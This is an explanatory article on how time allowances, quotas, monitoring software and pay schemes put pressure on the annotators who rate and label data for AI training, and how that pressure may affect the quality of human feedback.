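# Time pressure on annotators and the quality of human feedback in AI training

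## The people who label and rate for AI developers

Annotators are paid to label data, rate or compare the output of AI models, or write examples. AI developers use their work to train and test models. Job titles include search quality rater, AI trainer and internet safety evaluator. Many employers set a time that each task is supposed to take, while also instructing annotators to judge carefully. How well annotators judge under this time pressure affects systems that millions of people use.

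Nobody has a reliable count of the workforce. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, estimates that tens of thousands of people train the models behind today's AI products. The report is based on a 2025 survey of 160 annotators in the United States and interviews with 15 of them. The survey's organisers recruited through social media and worker networks, so the percentages may not hold for annotators in general.

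### Kinds of work

The simplest task is labeling, in which the annotator puts an image, a video or a piece of text into a category. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) lists filtering hate speech and classifying videos among the typical jobs. One American annotator in the union survey watches YouTube videos and marks whether they break the rules.

In a preference comparison, the annotator decides which of two model answers to the same question is better. This resembles an older kind of rating work for search engines. Kirn Gill II, who rates Google search results through Telus, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that he sees the results of one search from two versions of the algorithm side by side, and ranks them by how well they meet the user's need and by page quality.

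Some annotators write example answers, called written demonstrations, instead of choosing between answers. An accountant, for example, might write the reply that a chatbot should give to a question about depreciation. Developers then train the model to imitate these examples, a step known as supervised fine-tuning.

A rubric is a scoring guide that splits one judgement into several criteria. An annotator at GlobalLogic, a company that supplies raters to Google, judged answers on factual accuracy, tone, grammar, punctuation and relevance. Anthropic also used rubrics when it tested whether its model Claude Mythos 5.1 could help with biological and chemical weapons. Panels of experts and non-experts probed the model and used standardized rubrics to score how much it would help an attacker and how feasible the result was.

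The union interviewed an annotator on Google projects who spends her whole working day checking facts. She compared herself to a factory worker for knowledge. In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, annotators try to provoke the model into a harmful, biased or false answer. A former worker on the platform Outlier described having to keep trying on some assignments until the model broke.

Sometimes one person does several of these jobs. The GlobalLogic annotator who had become skilled at rating answers had her work changed without warning, and she now does something different each day.

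### From one comparison to a trained model

Learning from human feedback relies on people often being able to recognise a good answer even when nobody can write down a formula for one. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) traces the method to that observation. The best-known form of the method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

A user asks a chatbot whether two common medicines are safe together. The developer runs the model twice on this question and gets one long, reassuring answer and one shorter answer that warns of an interaction and recommends asking a pharmacist. An annotator reads the question and both answers, checks the answers against the project's guidelines, perhaps looks up the interaction, and picks the shorter answer. The developer stores the question, the chosen answer and the rejected answer as one record.

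Developers use many such records to train a reward model, a separate model that assigns a score to any answer. Training adjusts it until chosen answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. It can then score answers that no annotator has seen. Developers want this because a person needs minutes for a comparison, whereas the reward model can score answers continuously.

In the last stage, the chatbot model answers new questions and the reward model scores the answers. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The finished chatbot should therefore warn more often if annotators usually chose the answer with the correct warning, and less often if they usually chose the long, reassuring one. A single click has almost no effect by itself, but the later stages include no further check of the facts about the medicines.

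A common variant, direct preference optimization, drops the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the pairs. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) used it after supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers, which meant each choice counted twice, once as an example to imitate and once as the winner of a pair. Their training formula uses only the question and the two answers, so an annotator who checked the facts and one who glanced at the screen leave the same record if they click on the same answer.

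Human judgements also have uses beyond training chatbots. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* mentions evaluation benchmarks and safety classifiers (models that detect harmful text).

### Human feedback beside AI feedback

In 2026 annotators share this work with machines. Some tasks need no human opinion because a program can test whether code runs correctly, a solver can verify a mathematical result, and a proof checker can confirm each step of a proof. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) groups these as verifiable tasks. It also describes AI feedback, in which a model replaces the human annotator and compares the answers according to a written set of principles. AI feedback allows far larger datasets, but the developer then has to audit the biases of the grading model and the wording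 of the principles, which now matter as much as the consistency of annotators once did.

Developers' own documents show that people still do some of the labeling and rating. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing as tasks for workers from data platforms. The company repeated the list in September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Opus 5 lists preference data used in reinforcement learning but does not state whether people or models produced it. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* records human preference data in the later stages of training for Google's Gemini models and faults Google for not fully explaining how it acquires data.

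OpenAI appears to use people differently. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that the company and its vendors create training data for a wide variety of tasks, and that experienced professionals helped to produce examples of real office work. The summary does not mention preference comparisons, but it names three earlier OpenAI models as sources of synthetic (machine-made) data. Neither OpenAI's summary nor Anthropic's gives the number of human judgements, so the human share of the feedback remains unknown.

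Developers have also automated some of their testing. OpenAI ran new rounds of automated red-teaming on GPT-6 Astra, using AI attackers as the adversarial testers. The safety results in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* model card come from automated evaluations.

Cost explains much of the shift to AI feedback. Banerjee and colleagues estimated, based on an earlier project, that a human preference comparison costs about $1.30 and a synthetic one costs one to two cents. They then trained three small open models, of seven or eight billion parameters, on as much of each kind of data as different budgets would buy. Synthetic data brought most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars and then levelled off. Human data on helpfulness kept improving the models as the budget grew, and at $13,000 it overtook the best synthetic result for two of the three. Human data on summaries never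 caught up with synthetic data. These results favour AI feedback for small budgets, though an AI judge also decided which trained models were better. They are less informative about large developers that can afford human data well past the point where synthetic data levels off.

AI developers still pay people to write prompts and grade model output. Mercor, a platform that recruits lawyers, programmers and other professionals for this work, reached about $2 billion in annualized gross revenue by June 2026, up from $760 million four months earlier, according to the news site bianet.

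People also check the AI graders. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), AI judges and human annotators compared a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning. By majority vote, the AI judges favoured the newer version in 63.3% of cases and called 23.3% a tie. The human majority favoured the newer version in 50.7% of cases and the older one in 8.7%, which leaves about 41% as ties. Both groups saw an improvement, but the humans called more ties. The annotators were non-experts and the sample was small, so the gap does not show which group judged better.

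*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) deals with plans for repairing damage after an AI agent has done something harmful on a computer. An AI grader and a human annotator can judge these plans by the same criteria and still weigh them differently from one situation to the next. A reward model trained on the human choices learns the annotators' weightings without anyone having to spell them out.

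### What counts as quality

Employers and researchers use "quality" to mean several things, and one can be present without the others. The most familiar meaning is whether an answer matches a known correct one. A Telus annotator told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the company rates its workers every week with quality control tasks. At GlobalLogic, an annotator in Texas had to reach 97% accuracy under written instructions that did not cover the range of answers they had to rate.

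Such a score is meaningful only if a correct answer exists and the person who set the score knows it. A reviewer without business expertise marked down an answer by a former Outlier worker who was an expert in business. Google used to encourage raters to skip specialised content they lacked the knowledge to judge. In late 2024, according to the same report, it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood.

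When there is no answer key, researchers often measure agreement, the rate at which annotators give the same label to the same item. Raw agreement makes annotators look more consistent than they are, because two people who choose at random between two answers will match about half the time. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

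For *Human or Synthetic?*, two of the researchers independently judged the same 50 pairs of answers for each task. They agreed on 80% of the pairs for helpfulness (kappa 0.58) and 60% for summaries (kappa 0.21). Both knew the study and had good reason to take care, so the low agreement on summaries may reflect different preferences rather than carelessness. High agreement does not prove that annotators are correct either, since the same confident mistake can fool them both. Agreement is still useful evidence, but developers seldom publish it. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* cites a review that found no such statistics in the methods sections of most major RLHF papers.

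For a developer, good data is data that produces a better model. Banerjee and colleagues found that models trained on one widely used set of human preferences were much weaker than models trained on another. The gap remained after they restricted the subject matter and removed duplicates. Comparing trained models catches problems that an accuracy score might miss, but developers get the result only after training, and it does not show which annotator went wrong or why.

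### From developer to annotator

Developers rarely employ annotators directly and instead buy the work from vendors, companies that supply annotators or their labour. Silva, writing for SOMO, a Dutch research centre that studies multinational companies, counted at least 30 vendors supplying Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia (*Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*). Amazon appeared to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft appeared to use 15 each. Silva worked from public sources and considers the list incomplete. In 2025, Amazon, Google and Meta refused to disclose which annotation services they used.

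GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese firm Hitachi, employs some of its annotators directly and obtains others from at least seven staffing firms. An annotator on a Google project may therefore work for a firm called Digitive, which supplies workers to GlobalLogic, which supplies them to Google. One annotator in that position told the union that they received no holiday pay or sick leave, though GlobalLogic's own employees had these benefits.

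Working conditions depend heavily on the type of vendor. People in annotation centres work shifts in an office. Arends (2026), in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, describes a woman under the name Grace who worked from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. in Nairobi for Sama, an outsourcing firm based in San Francisco. She earned about $230 a month before tax and trained AI systems for Meta with Meta's own software. According to Tech Policy Press, technology companies favour large subcontractors for their reputation and perceived trustworthiness, and outsource work that depends on context, such as content moderation, to specific suppliers.

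Many of the American annotators in the union survey work for agencies. Vendors such as Telus and the staffing firms that supply workers to GlobalLogic hire people who often work from home for an hourly wage. Of the respondents, 36% were full-time employees and 45% were part-time. The part-timers earned a median of $14.60 an hour.

Online platforms treat annotators as independent contractors. Amazon opened one of the first, Mechanical Turk, in 2005; Outlier, owned by Scale AI, is a newer example. These platforms typically pay by the task, and Silva notes that payment can depend on the client approving the work. Contractors in the survey reported median pay of about $21 an hour, higher than the median for part-time employees, but American law does not entitle them to a minimum wage or overtime pay. Expert platforms such as Mercor recruit professionals on similar terms, though some projects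 pay by the hour.

All three arrangements leave the developer with influence over people it does not employ. A single client can account for 14% to 48% of a vendor's revenue. Google provided roughly 30% of Appen's revenue when it ended their contract in 2024. Annotators on the project had won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour a year earlier. Google cited efficiency and moved the work to other suppliers. A vendor that depends this much on one client has little room to refuse that client's proposed price or deadline.

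## How time allowances and quotas are set

A time allowance, the time that a task is supposed to take, depends on the client's budget and delivery date, though annotators usually see only the final number. Suppose a client wants ten people to label 50,000 images in ten working days. At eight hours a day the team has 800 hours, so each person must label 62.5 images an hour, or one every 58 seconds. If people who have tried the task can label only 50 an hour, the same team needs twelve and a half days. The client can then wait, pay for more annotators or insist on the faster pace.

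In interviews for *RE for AI in Practice* (2025), practitioners at companies that build automated driving systems described tight deadlines that made them trade accuracy for speed, and strict budgets that made them cut back on checking. Halving the manual reviews, for instance, had let misclassified objects through in the unchecked data. One participant estimated that fixing such errors costs three times as much as labeling properly to begin with. Another called the process of defining annotation requirements mostly ad hoc, because the requirements change while the data is still coming in. A time allowance set at the start of such a project may therefore no longer fit the task by the end.

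Drawing on SOMO's research, Dias (2026) likewise reports in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* that large technology companies can influence conditions at their vendors by cutting costs and demanding tight deadlines.

### How client and vendor agree on a figure

In annotation centres, the main time allowance is the average handling time (AHT), which the client and the vendor agree on for each type of task. Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues (2023) observed this at two centres in India between June and August 2022. The first author spent 160 hours there, observed eight teams, talked with 30 annotators, 8 team leads and 7 managers, and interviewed nine senior staff at length. Both centres belonged to the network of one company, which gave the researchers access. Their staff matched products for price comparisons, checked road signs for a mapping system and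 helped run shops without cashiers. None of these projects involved comparing chatbot answers, so the study is better evidence of how clients and vendors set targets than of how long a preference comparison should take.

The centres set a target through benchmarking. When a new type of task arrives, some annotators work on a sample and count how many tasks each finishes in an hour. A manager averages the counts and sends the result to the client as a proposed target. Production starts only after the client approves it.

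Clients often wanted more tasks per hour than annotators managed in trials. On one mapping project, annotators completed 50 tasks an hour in the trial, but the client expected 60 to 70, which would cut the time for each task from 72 seconds to between 51 and 60. A senior team lead explained that clients support such demands by pointing to samples they have worked through themselves. An assistant manager on the shop project said the client there suggests that the next set should go faster than the 100 tasks an hour the team did on the last few sets, because the client's algorithm has since learned from those annotations.

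The vendor can object, but its managers are usually trying to sell the same client more work. One of the two centres had a team of five working for a large corporation in 2012, and ten years later more than 1,500 of its annotators worked for that client. The other centre checked the quality of every task at its own expense, hoping that the client would eventually pay for dedicated checkers. A manager who insists on 50 tasks an hour may put such a contract at risk. The annotators who did the trial know the material best but take no part in the negotiation.

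Another weakness of benchmarking, which better bargaining would not remove, is that the trial lasts about an hour, while annotators then do the same task all day, possibly for weeks. A senior manager at the company's headquarters complained that clients do not acknowledge that nobody can keep up the first hour's pace. A longer trial, with some measurements taken late in a shift, would give a more realistic average.

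Some targets spread from one project to another. *How is Data Work for AI Counted (and accounted for)*, a blog post by Chandhiramowuli for the German foundation FES, describes a target of six seconds for drawing a box around an object in an image, which a senior annotation manager in India called the industry standard. At that rate, an annotator would draw 600 boxes an hour without a pause. Six seconds may be enough for a parked car in daylight, but a pedestrian half hidden behind a van at night takes more thought. The claim that this target is standard comes from one manager, but if clients believe it, a vendor that asks for nine seconds has to explain why its annotators are slower than everyone else's.

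The type of contract determines who gains from a faster pace. Some clients of the Indian centres paid for a volume of work, such as 50,000 tasks a day. Under such a contract, the vendor saves on wages when each task takes less time. Other clients paid for a number of people, such as 75 full-time annotators. These clients get more labels for the same money when the annotators work faster.

### Hourly counts, goodwill scores and points

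Once the client has approved a figure, team leads turn it into a quota, a required number of finished tasks per hour or day. In almost every project that Chandhiramowuli and colleagues observed, annotators entered their count in a shared spreadsheet each hour. One team lead announced that everyone had to complete at least 25 tasks an hour, and that only those who had done so could leave for lunch.

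Team leads also treat a low count as a warning that the software may be slow or that an annotator may not have understood the instructions. Das, a junior team lead on the product matching project, watched for people who had matched only 30 or 40 products in the morning when the day's target was 250. He expected them to make more errors in the afternoon as they tried to catch up. Someone with 40 matches after four hours would have to do more than 50 an hour for the next four, about five times the morning's pace. Das was speaking from experience and had not measured the effect.

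Hourly targets did not suit the shop project, where an annotator might receive 6 tasks in one hour and 20 in the next, so the centre compared handling times with the agreed AHT instead. Every day a support team calculated the previous day's average for each type of task and each annotator, and coloured it green if it met the agreed figure and red if it did not. The researchers published a sample week, with the numbers altered to protect the client. In that week, the team's daily average for checking a bill ranged from 5.6 to 7.2 minutes, above the 4.9-minute allowance on all seven days. Because the numbers were altered, they are not evidence of how often real allowances were too short. But this pattern would give a vendor good grounds for reopening the negotiation, because slow individuals are unlikely to be the reason a whole team misses a target every day.

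An annotator's counts went into a performance score from 1 to 4, which combined productivity, accuracy and "goodwill". Managers judged goodwill by whether the annotator was compliant and flexible, took on tasks without being asked, supported teammates and often requested time off. An annotator who objected to the pace therefore had reason to worry about the mark for compliance. Helping a colleague could earn some credit for goodwill, but the records of time and errors assigned each task to one person, even when several had worked on it. For example, when an adult and three children went through a shop together, three or four annotators shared the work on one bill, each following one child on video to see what ended up in the basket.

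The counts influenced which tasks people were willing to do. An annotator called Teju could not tell whether a product was a film or a video game, and neither could her colleagues. One of them advised her to skip it because a drop in accuracy would lead to a meeting and a lecture. The client lost a human judgement on the kind of item its software could not resolve.

Vendors have tried to make quotas fairer to annotators who do different mixes of work. Kognic's *Experiment* describes a trial by an annotation company that replaced task counts with points. A flat box around an object earns 5 points, a three-dimensional box earns 10, a changing property of an object earns half a point, and a completed task earns 20. A task with four flat boxes and two three-dimensional ones earns 60. Annotators can see their points for the current task, their progress towards a daily target and how they compare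 with the team.

Points correct for a flaw in a plain count of images, which treats an image with two cars the same as one with thirty. They do not distinguish an easy box from a hard one. Kognic scores quality separately by reviewing some of the work. For example, 4 errors among 80 reviewed objects give a score of 95%. Managers can set an ambitious target at the start or raise the target gradually.

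### The timer on the screen

Raters on Google projects work to a time allowance called the average estimated time, or AET. A Telus rater told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that RatersHub, the software for these projects, times each task. The interviewees describe AETs as figures they are given. One contractor, who works for GlobalLogic through Digitive, called the AET "the almighty driver" and believed that managers often knew when an AET was wrong.

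Competition between vendors may push these figures down before raters see them. Another Digitive worker recalled a meeting where the person in charge of rating projects for Google warned the staff, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job", explaining that the company did not have the project yet. If the worker remembered correctly, the vendor was relying partly on its raters' speed to win the contract.

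An average time per task becomes a much stricter limit when software applies it to every task. If nine tasks take four minutes each and a tenth takes fourteen, the average is five minutes. An annotator judged only on the daily average can spend fourteen minutes on the difficult task and still meet a five-minute target. If the software instead limits each task to five minutes, the annotator has time left over on the nine short tasks but cannot finish the tenth properly.

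Several annotators have described strict time limits. A Telus rater had five minutes to decide whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even when the video was three hours long. A former Outlier worker remembered projects with an average of five minutes per task, on which some tasks required reading an essay, grading it and writing feedback. On certain projects, tasks also expired after a maximum time, in which case the worker was not paid. In *digital boss*, a personal account of AI training work, Salomons (2026) recalled tools that timed out and gave the task to someone else. When he worked in government, his team would delay a launch for weeks to fix a bug. In AI training, he felt he had to rush tasks such as matching images and reviewing AI output, even though he was quick with a computer.

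An annotator who thinks a time limit is wrong can usually escalate, skip or release the task, but the limit stays in place for the next person. Using these options can also count against the annotator. Ed Stackhouse, a rater on Google projects, said in an Alphabet Workers Union press release that raters could release tasks that allowed too little time, but that an automated system might lock the account of anyone who did so too often. Google has disputed that AI automatically flags raters for exceeding time targets.

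### Google's Bard in 2023

Stackhouse worked for Appen, one of the vendors that supplied raters for Bard, the Google chatbot later renamed Gemini. In May 2023 he wrote to Congress that the speed at which raters had to review content could make Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous" product. Two months later, Alba (2023) used internal documents and conversations with six current contract workers to report the Bloomberg article *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*. Some tasks that involved auditing Bard's answers had deadlines as short as three minutes. The workers said that their work had grown in volume and complexity as Google tried to catch up with OpenAI.

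The guidelines reduced the checking that raters had to do. Raters judging whether an answer was helpful were to look for misleading content using what they already knew or a quick web search. The guidelines included the sentence "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." In one example, an answer about Michael Jackson gave the wrong release year for the film *Moonwalker*, which was classed as a minor error. Another example concerned the right dose of lisinopril, a medicine for high blood pressure. A quick search is a reasonable standard for checking a film's release year but a weak one for checking a dose.

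Google replied that some of the workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating other things, such as tone and presentation. Three minutes may well be enough to judge tone, but the same guidelines also asked raters to make sure that answers did not contain inaccurate or misleading information, so accuracy was at least part of the job on some tasks. Google added that ratings do not directly affect its models' output and are only one of its ways of promoting accuracy. Ratings could still affect later answers through training, though Google's reply does not establish how much they mattered for Bard.

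Google said that it did not employ the raters and that its suppliers set their hours, pay and tasks. Appen did not respond to Bloomberg. Alba does not establish whether Google or a vendor chose the three-minute deadlines. The raters could not easily find out, because their only way to contact Google was a comments box on each task. In June, Appen dismissed six of them, citing business conditions. They filed a complaint alleging that they were dismissed because of their organising and Stackhouse's letter. They had their jobs back before the end of the month.

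The complaint about pace soon reached other companies. In September 2023, Representative Pramila Jayapal and Senator Edward Markey led a group of lawmakers who wrote to nine AI companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, about overworked and underpaid data workers. Jayapal's office published the letter with *Rep. Jayapal, Sen. Markey Lead Colleagues in Demanding Answers from AI Companies* (2023).

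### How common short allowances are

AWU-CWA and TechEquity tried to count such experiences in a 2025 survey. They tested the questionnaire on members of the Alphabet Workers Union before circulating it more widely. The 160 respondents named 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize.

Of the respondents, 69% had to meet AETs in their jobs, or about 110 people if everyone answered the question. More than half of this group felt AETs were often too short to complete a task accurately. More than 60% escalated or skipped tasks at least occasionally because of short AETs, and 33% did so frequently every week. It is unclear whether the last two percentages are of all respondents or only of those with AETs. The 60% would be at least 96 people in the first case and about 66 in the second.

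People with a grievance are more likely to fill in a questionnaire from a union that organises them, so the survey may overstate how common short allowances are. Respondents reported whether they felt rushed, but no one compared their ratings with correct answers. The skipping figures are somewhat more reliable because they concern something people did, although they still depend on memory. The survey is good evidence that short allowances exist at several vendors, but it provides little basis for estimating the share of all annotators who have them.

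bianet's *Humans in the machine* gives an account from outside the union. It describes a communications specialist, identified as Victoria, who had joined a leading AI lab's project through a talent platform. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time for each task, and the number of people on the project tripled. Victoria thought the client wanted to make sure no task ever sat idle. Her story and Salomons's show that tight limits continued after Bard and are not confined to low-paid rating work. Each concerns one person on unnamed projects, so they cannot show whether allowances have become shorter overall since 2023.

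### What fits into five minutes

A simple calculation shows how quickly reading uses up an allowance. Suppose that an annotator has five minutes to compare two chatbot answers of 500 words each, and reads 238 words a minute, a plausible speed for an adult reading English prose silently. Reading both answers once takes

1,000 ÷ 238 ≈ 4.2 minutes,

or 4 minutes and 12 seconds. The annotator has 48 seconds left to read the user's question, check any facts, choose an answer and enter the rating.

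The result depends on the assumed reading speed. Someone who reads 300 words a minute has 1 minute and 40 seconds left, while someone who reads 200 has no time left. With a three-minute deadline, the annotator in the example would run out of time after about 714 words, well into the second answer. People can sometimes decide sooner, for instance when one answer opens with an obvious mistake, but others will need to reread both answers.

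Length matters even more than reading speed. Two 150-word answers take about 1 minute and 16 seconds to read, which leaves more than three and a half minutes of a five-minute allowance for checking. The same allowance can be much too short for a pair of longer answers. The software already has the text, so a developer could avoid much of this problem by calculating the allowance from the word count and adding a set amount of time for checking. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a paper on measuring agreement between annotators, recommends basing hourly pay on observed completion times, paying more for complex items and avoiding excessive time caps.

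### The case for time allowances

One legitimate reason clients want a time allowance is that it makes the cost predictable. If a vendor charges $12 an hour and its annotators finish 50 tasks an hour, 50,000 tasks take 1,000 hours and cost $12,000. Without an estimate of the time per task, the client would be agreeing to pay for an unknown number of hours.

An allowance also lets a client compare bids by price per task. A second vendor might charge $10 an hour and finish 40 tasks in that time, which comes to 25 cents per task, against 24 cents for the vendor with the higher hourly rate. The comparison is fair only if both deliver work of similar quality. A vendor can also make its bid look cheaper by promising a pace that its annotators cannot sustain.

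Clients also worry about padded hours, especially when annotators work from home for an hourly wage. A client that sees twenty minutes logged for a short comparison cannot tell whether the annotator was checking a difficult claim or taking a break. An expected time gives the client a reason to ask about the entry. It can also protect vendors and annotators, who can cite an agreed AHT if a client later demands more for the same price.

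Kognic also defends targets as a way to develop skill. The company typically sees up to a threefold difference in output between annotators. It expects those below the target to improve with help from experts and the fastest to level off once they reach it, making the team's output more even within one to three weeks. Kognic insists that people should meet targets through skill, not stress or longer hours. It claims that speed and quality go together, but its account does not compare error rates before and after the targets were introduced.

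These arguments support estimating how long tasks take on average, but they are weaker reasons to cut off each task at that average. A budget only requires the total hours to be accurate, and a client can check for padding in an annotator's hours over a week. Platforms do need some cut-off, because a remote worker may abandon a task without telling anyone, and someone else then has to take it over. A limit several times longer than the average would still allow abandoned tasks to be reassigned, while leaving time for the occasional fourteen-minute task.

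## How monitoring and pay push annotators to hurry

A time allowance affects how fast annotators work only if the employer records their time and acts on the record. Vendors record this time with monitoring software. An annotator who looks too slow may get a warning, fewer tasks or a suspension, and under many pay arrangements also earns less per hour.

### What vendors record

The most basic way to monitor annotators is to time their tasks. A Digitive worker who checks facts for Google projects told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that she has five minutes for each task and that her employers closely monitor how long she takes.

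Annotation centres also record attendance. Grace, who worked nights for Sama in Nairobi, told Arends that she began each shift with a biometric check-in and then switched on Zoho, Sama's attendance software. She said that Meta, the client, had its own tracking system, which recorded everything from bathroom breaks to daily productivity. If she is right, Meta could follow the pace of people it did not employ. Neither Meta nor Sama responded to a request for comment.

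Platforms cannot supervise annotators in an office, so they collect data from the annotators' own computers. Outlier published terms for screen monitoring in August 2026, according to Centrum.cz's *Trénují umělou inteligenci, ale někdo sleduje i je*, a Czech news report. On selected projects, the platform takes a screenshot about once a minute, and in some cases it may record video. Outlier warns that the images can include private messages and notifications. Its owner, Scale AI, says that workers opt into a screen-recording tool and switch it on themselves. That choice is less free if workers who decline cannot find other projects.

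In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale in four European countries. It alleged that up to 19 trackers on Outlier followed people as they worked, collecting data that included keystrokes and mouse movements recorded every few seconds. Reuters' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance* adds that DiPLab, a research collective in Paris, found that the resulting file could be turned into a video replay of a whole work session. Scale called the claims unfounded and inaccurate. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*, in the newsletter Popular AI (2026), reports that regulators had not established any wrongdoing by 3 November.

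The complaints are about the data that Outlier collects, and some of the trackers belong to advertising and analytics services. The complaints do not prove that Scale uses mouse movements to judge anyone's pace.

The evidence of what vendors do with such data is clearer at Mercor, the platform for professionals. Insightful, which sells monitoring software, describes its work for Mercor in a marketing page, *Minimizing Work Fraud While Hyperscaling*. The software tracks time for more than 30,000 contractors and sends an alert when someone's activity departs from set norms. Dashboards show the top 10% of performers and contractors with unusually long stretches of low activity. Mercor can cap the hours each contractor logs per project and per week, and the data goes directly into its billing. Insightful quotes a Mercor executive who called the data the core source of truth for decisions about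 payment and compliance.

### How an activity score penalises reading

In a later part of the blog series about his AI training job, Salomons describes working under an activity score, a number that monitoring software computes from mouse and keyboard use. He started in late 2025 and does not name the employer. Before he could work, he had to install software that tracked his time and scored his productivity.

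As he understood it, the score counted mouse movement as work and fell if he kept the mouse still for more than a few seconds. Anyone below 65% risked going on a "managed list" with restricted access to tasks. He got into the habit of pushing the mouse slowly around the desk while he read. Eventually he stopped accepting tasks that involved reading or watching video, because they would lower his score however well he did them.

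A simple version of such a score shows why this happens. Suppose the software divides time into ten-second slots and counts a slot as active if the mouse or keyboard moves. An annotator spends five minutes, or 30 slots, on a preference comparison. For the first four minutes she reads, scrolling once every thirty seconds, so 8 of 24 slots are active. She spends the last minute clicking and typing, which adds 6 more. Her score is 14 out of 30, or 47%. A colleague who scrolls through both answers in thirty seconds and takes a minute to fill in the form scores 100%.

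The careful annotator needs 20 active slots to meet a 65% threshold, six more than she has. She can gain them by nudging the mouse, which does not improve her judgement, or by reading less.

Researchers have also used mouse and keyboard activity as a sign of work. Toxtli, Suri and Savage (2021), in *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work*, tracked 100 people on Mechanical Turk for a week with a browser plugin. The plugin counted them as active on a page if the page was in front and they moved the mouse, scrolled, clicked or typed within a certain period. Some undercounting of silent reading is acceptable in a study of average working time, but it is more serious when it determines whether a particular person gets more work.

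Insightful's software also looks for fake activity, such as the constant movement of a mouse jiggler, a device that makes an idle computer look busy. Someone who keeps moving the mouse while reading, as Salomons did, could conceivably trigger the same alert. Insightful gives no figures on how often its software flags people who are working.

Salomons does not say that he was ever put on the managed list, and the threshold he describes comes only from his own account of an unnamed employer. Insightful's page shows that a large vendor monitors for low activity, but it does not mention a threshold or an automatic punishment. Activity monitoring is therefore well documented, but it is unknown how many annotators' work depends on a score like the one Salomons describes.

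### Fewer tasks, lost tasks and suspension

An annotator can lose income over a poor performance figure without being dismissed. Kings Korodi, who co-founded an organisation for African tech workers, told Arends that productivity metrics, accuracy scores and automated task allocation directly shape workers' pace and income. On a platform with no guaranteed hours, a vendor can cut an annotator's earnings just by offering fewer tasks.

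Workers can lose pay for work they have already done when a task expires. A former worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that some adversarial testing on Outlier had a two-hour limit. If the model had not given a bad answer by then, the worker earned nothing.

Toxtli and colleagues used a plugin to track how workers on Mechanical Turk spent their time. The workers spent a median of 4.5 minutes a day on tasks that expired and went unpaid, more than on any other unpaid activity. Unpaid activities, which also included searching for tasks and managing payments, took up a third of their time. Counting this time lowered the median wage from $3.76 to $2.83 an hour. The plugin's records are firmer evidence than workers' memories, but they come from an older platform with mostly small tasks.

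Suspension is the harshest of the common penalties short of dismissal. In the union survey, 31% of respondents had experienced one, and 88% of those received no pay while it lasted. If all 160 people answered, that is about 50 people, of whom 44 went unpaid. (The survey report also describes the 31% as "nearly a quarter", so one of the two must be a slip.)

It is unclear how many of these suspensions were related to speed. The former Outlier worker lost access for three months after a notice about violating community guidelines. Customer support replied with what looked like a template, and a manager eventually got the account restored. The worker concluded that an automated system had flagged the account without good reason. Krista Pawloski, who works on Mechanical Turk, said the platform never explains suspensions, on the grounds that explanations would help scammers.

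Platforms are equally secretive about the standards annotators have to meet. Only 14% of respondents found the metrics for remaining in good standing completely clear, while 50% found them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. Josh Dzieza, who interviewed dozens of workers for a feature in The Verge, wrote that each platform has a "unique and mysterious recipe of productivity metrics".

Unclear metrics can make people work faster than the employer requires. If annotators knew that the vendor acted only when their average exceeded six minutes, they could use all six. When they don't know the limit, it is safer to work well below it. A Digitive contractor said they didn't know whether they were in the middle of the group or at the top, and that this uncertainty drove people to overwork until they burned out.

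Managers can also push annotators to make up for a disputed mark by doing more tasks. The former Outlier worker recalled that managers, instead of handling an appeal properly, called it "a numbers game" and advised doing more good work to raise the average. Suppose an annotator has 18 acceptable tasks out of 20, a score of 90%, and believes that one of the two failures was a reviewer's mistake. A successful appeal would raise the score to 95%, which would otherwise take another 20 tasks with no errors.

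### Piece rates, hourly pay and capped hourly pay

Even without monitoring, pay can reward speed. Under a piece rate, annotators earn a fixed amount per finished task, so working faster raises their hourly income. With ordinary hourly pay, they earn the same per hour at any pace. Some employers mix the two by paying an hourly wage only up to the time allowance.

The table compares what an annotator would earn per hour if every task took three, five or nine minutes. The allowance is five minutes.

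| Time per task | Piece rate of $1.50 | $18 an hour | $18 an hour, capped at five minutes per task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 minutes | $30 | $18 | $18 |
| 5 minutes | $18 | $18 | $18 |
| 9 minutes | $10 | $18 | $10 |

Capped pay gives annotators no financial reason to rush an easy task, because they earn nothing extra for finishing early. But on every task that needs more than five minutes, they lose just as much money as they would under the piece rate, and those are often the tasks that need the most judgement.

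A Telus rater described this arrangement to AWU-CWA and TechEquity. As the rater understood it, someone who spent ten minutes on a YouTube video with a five-minute allowance would be paid for only five. At the $14 an hour that other Telus workers reported, that works out to $7 per hour worked.

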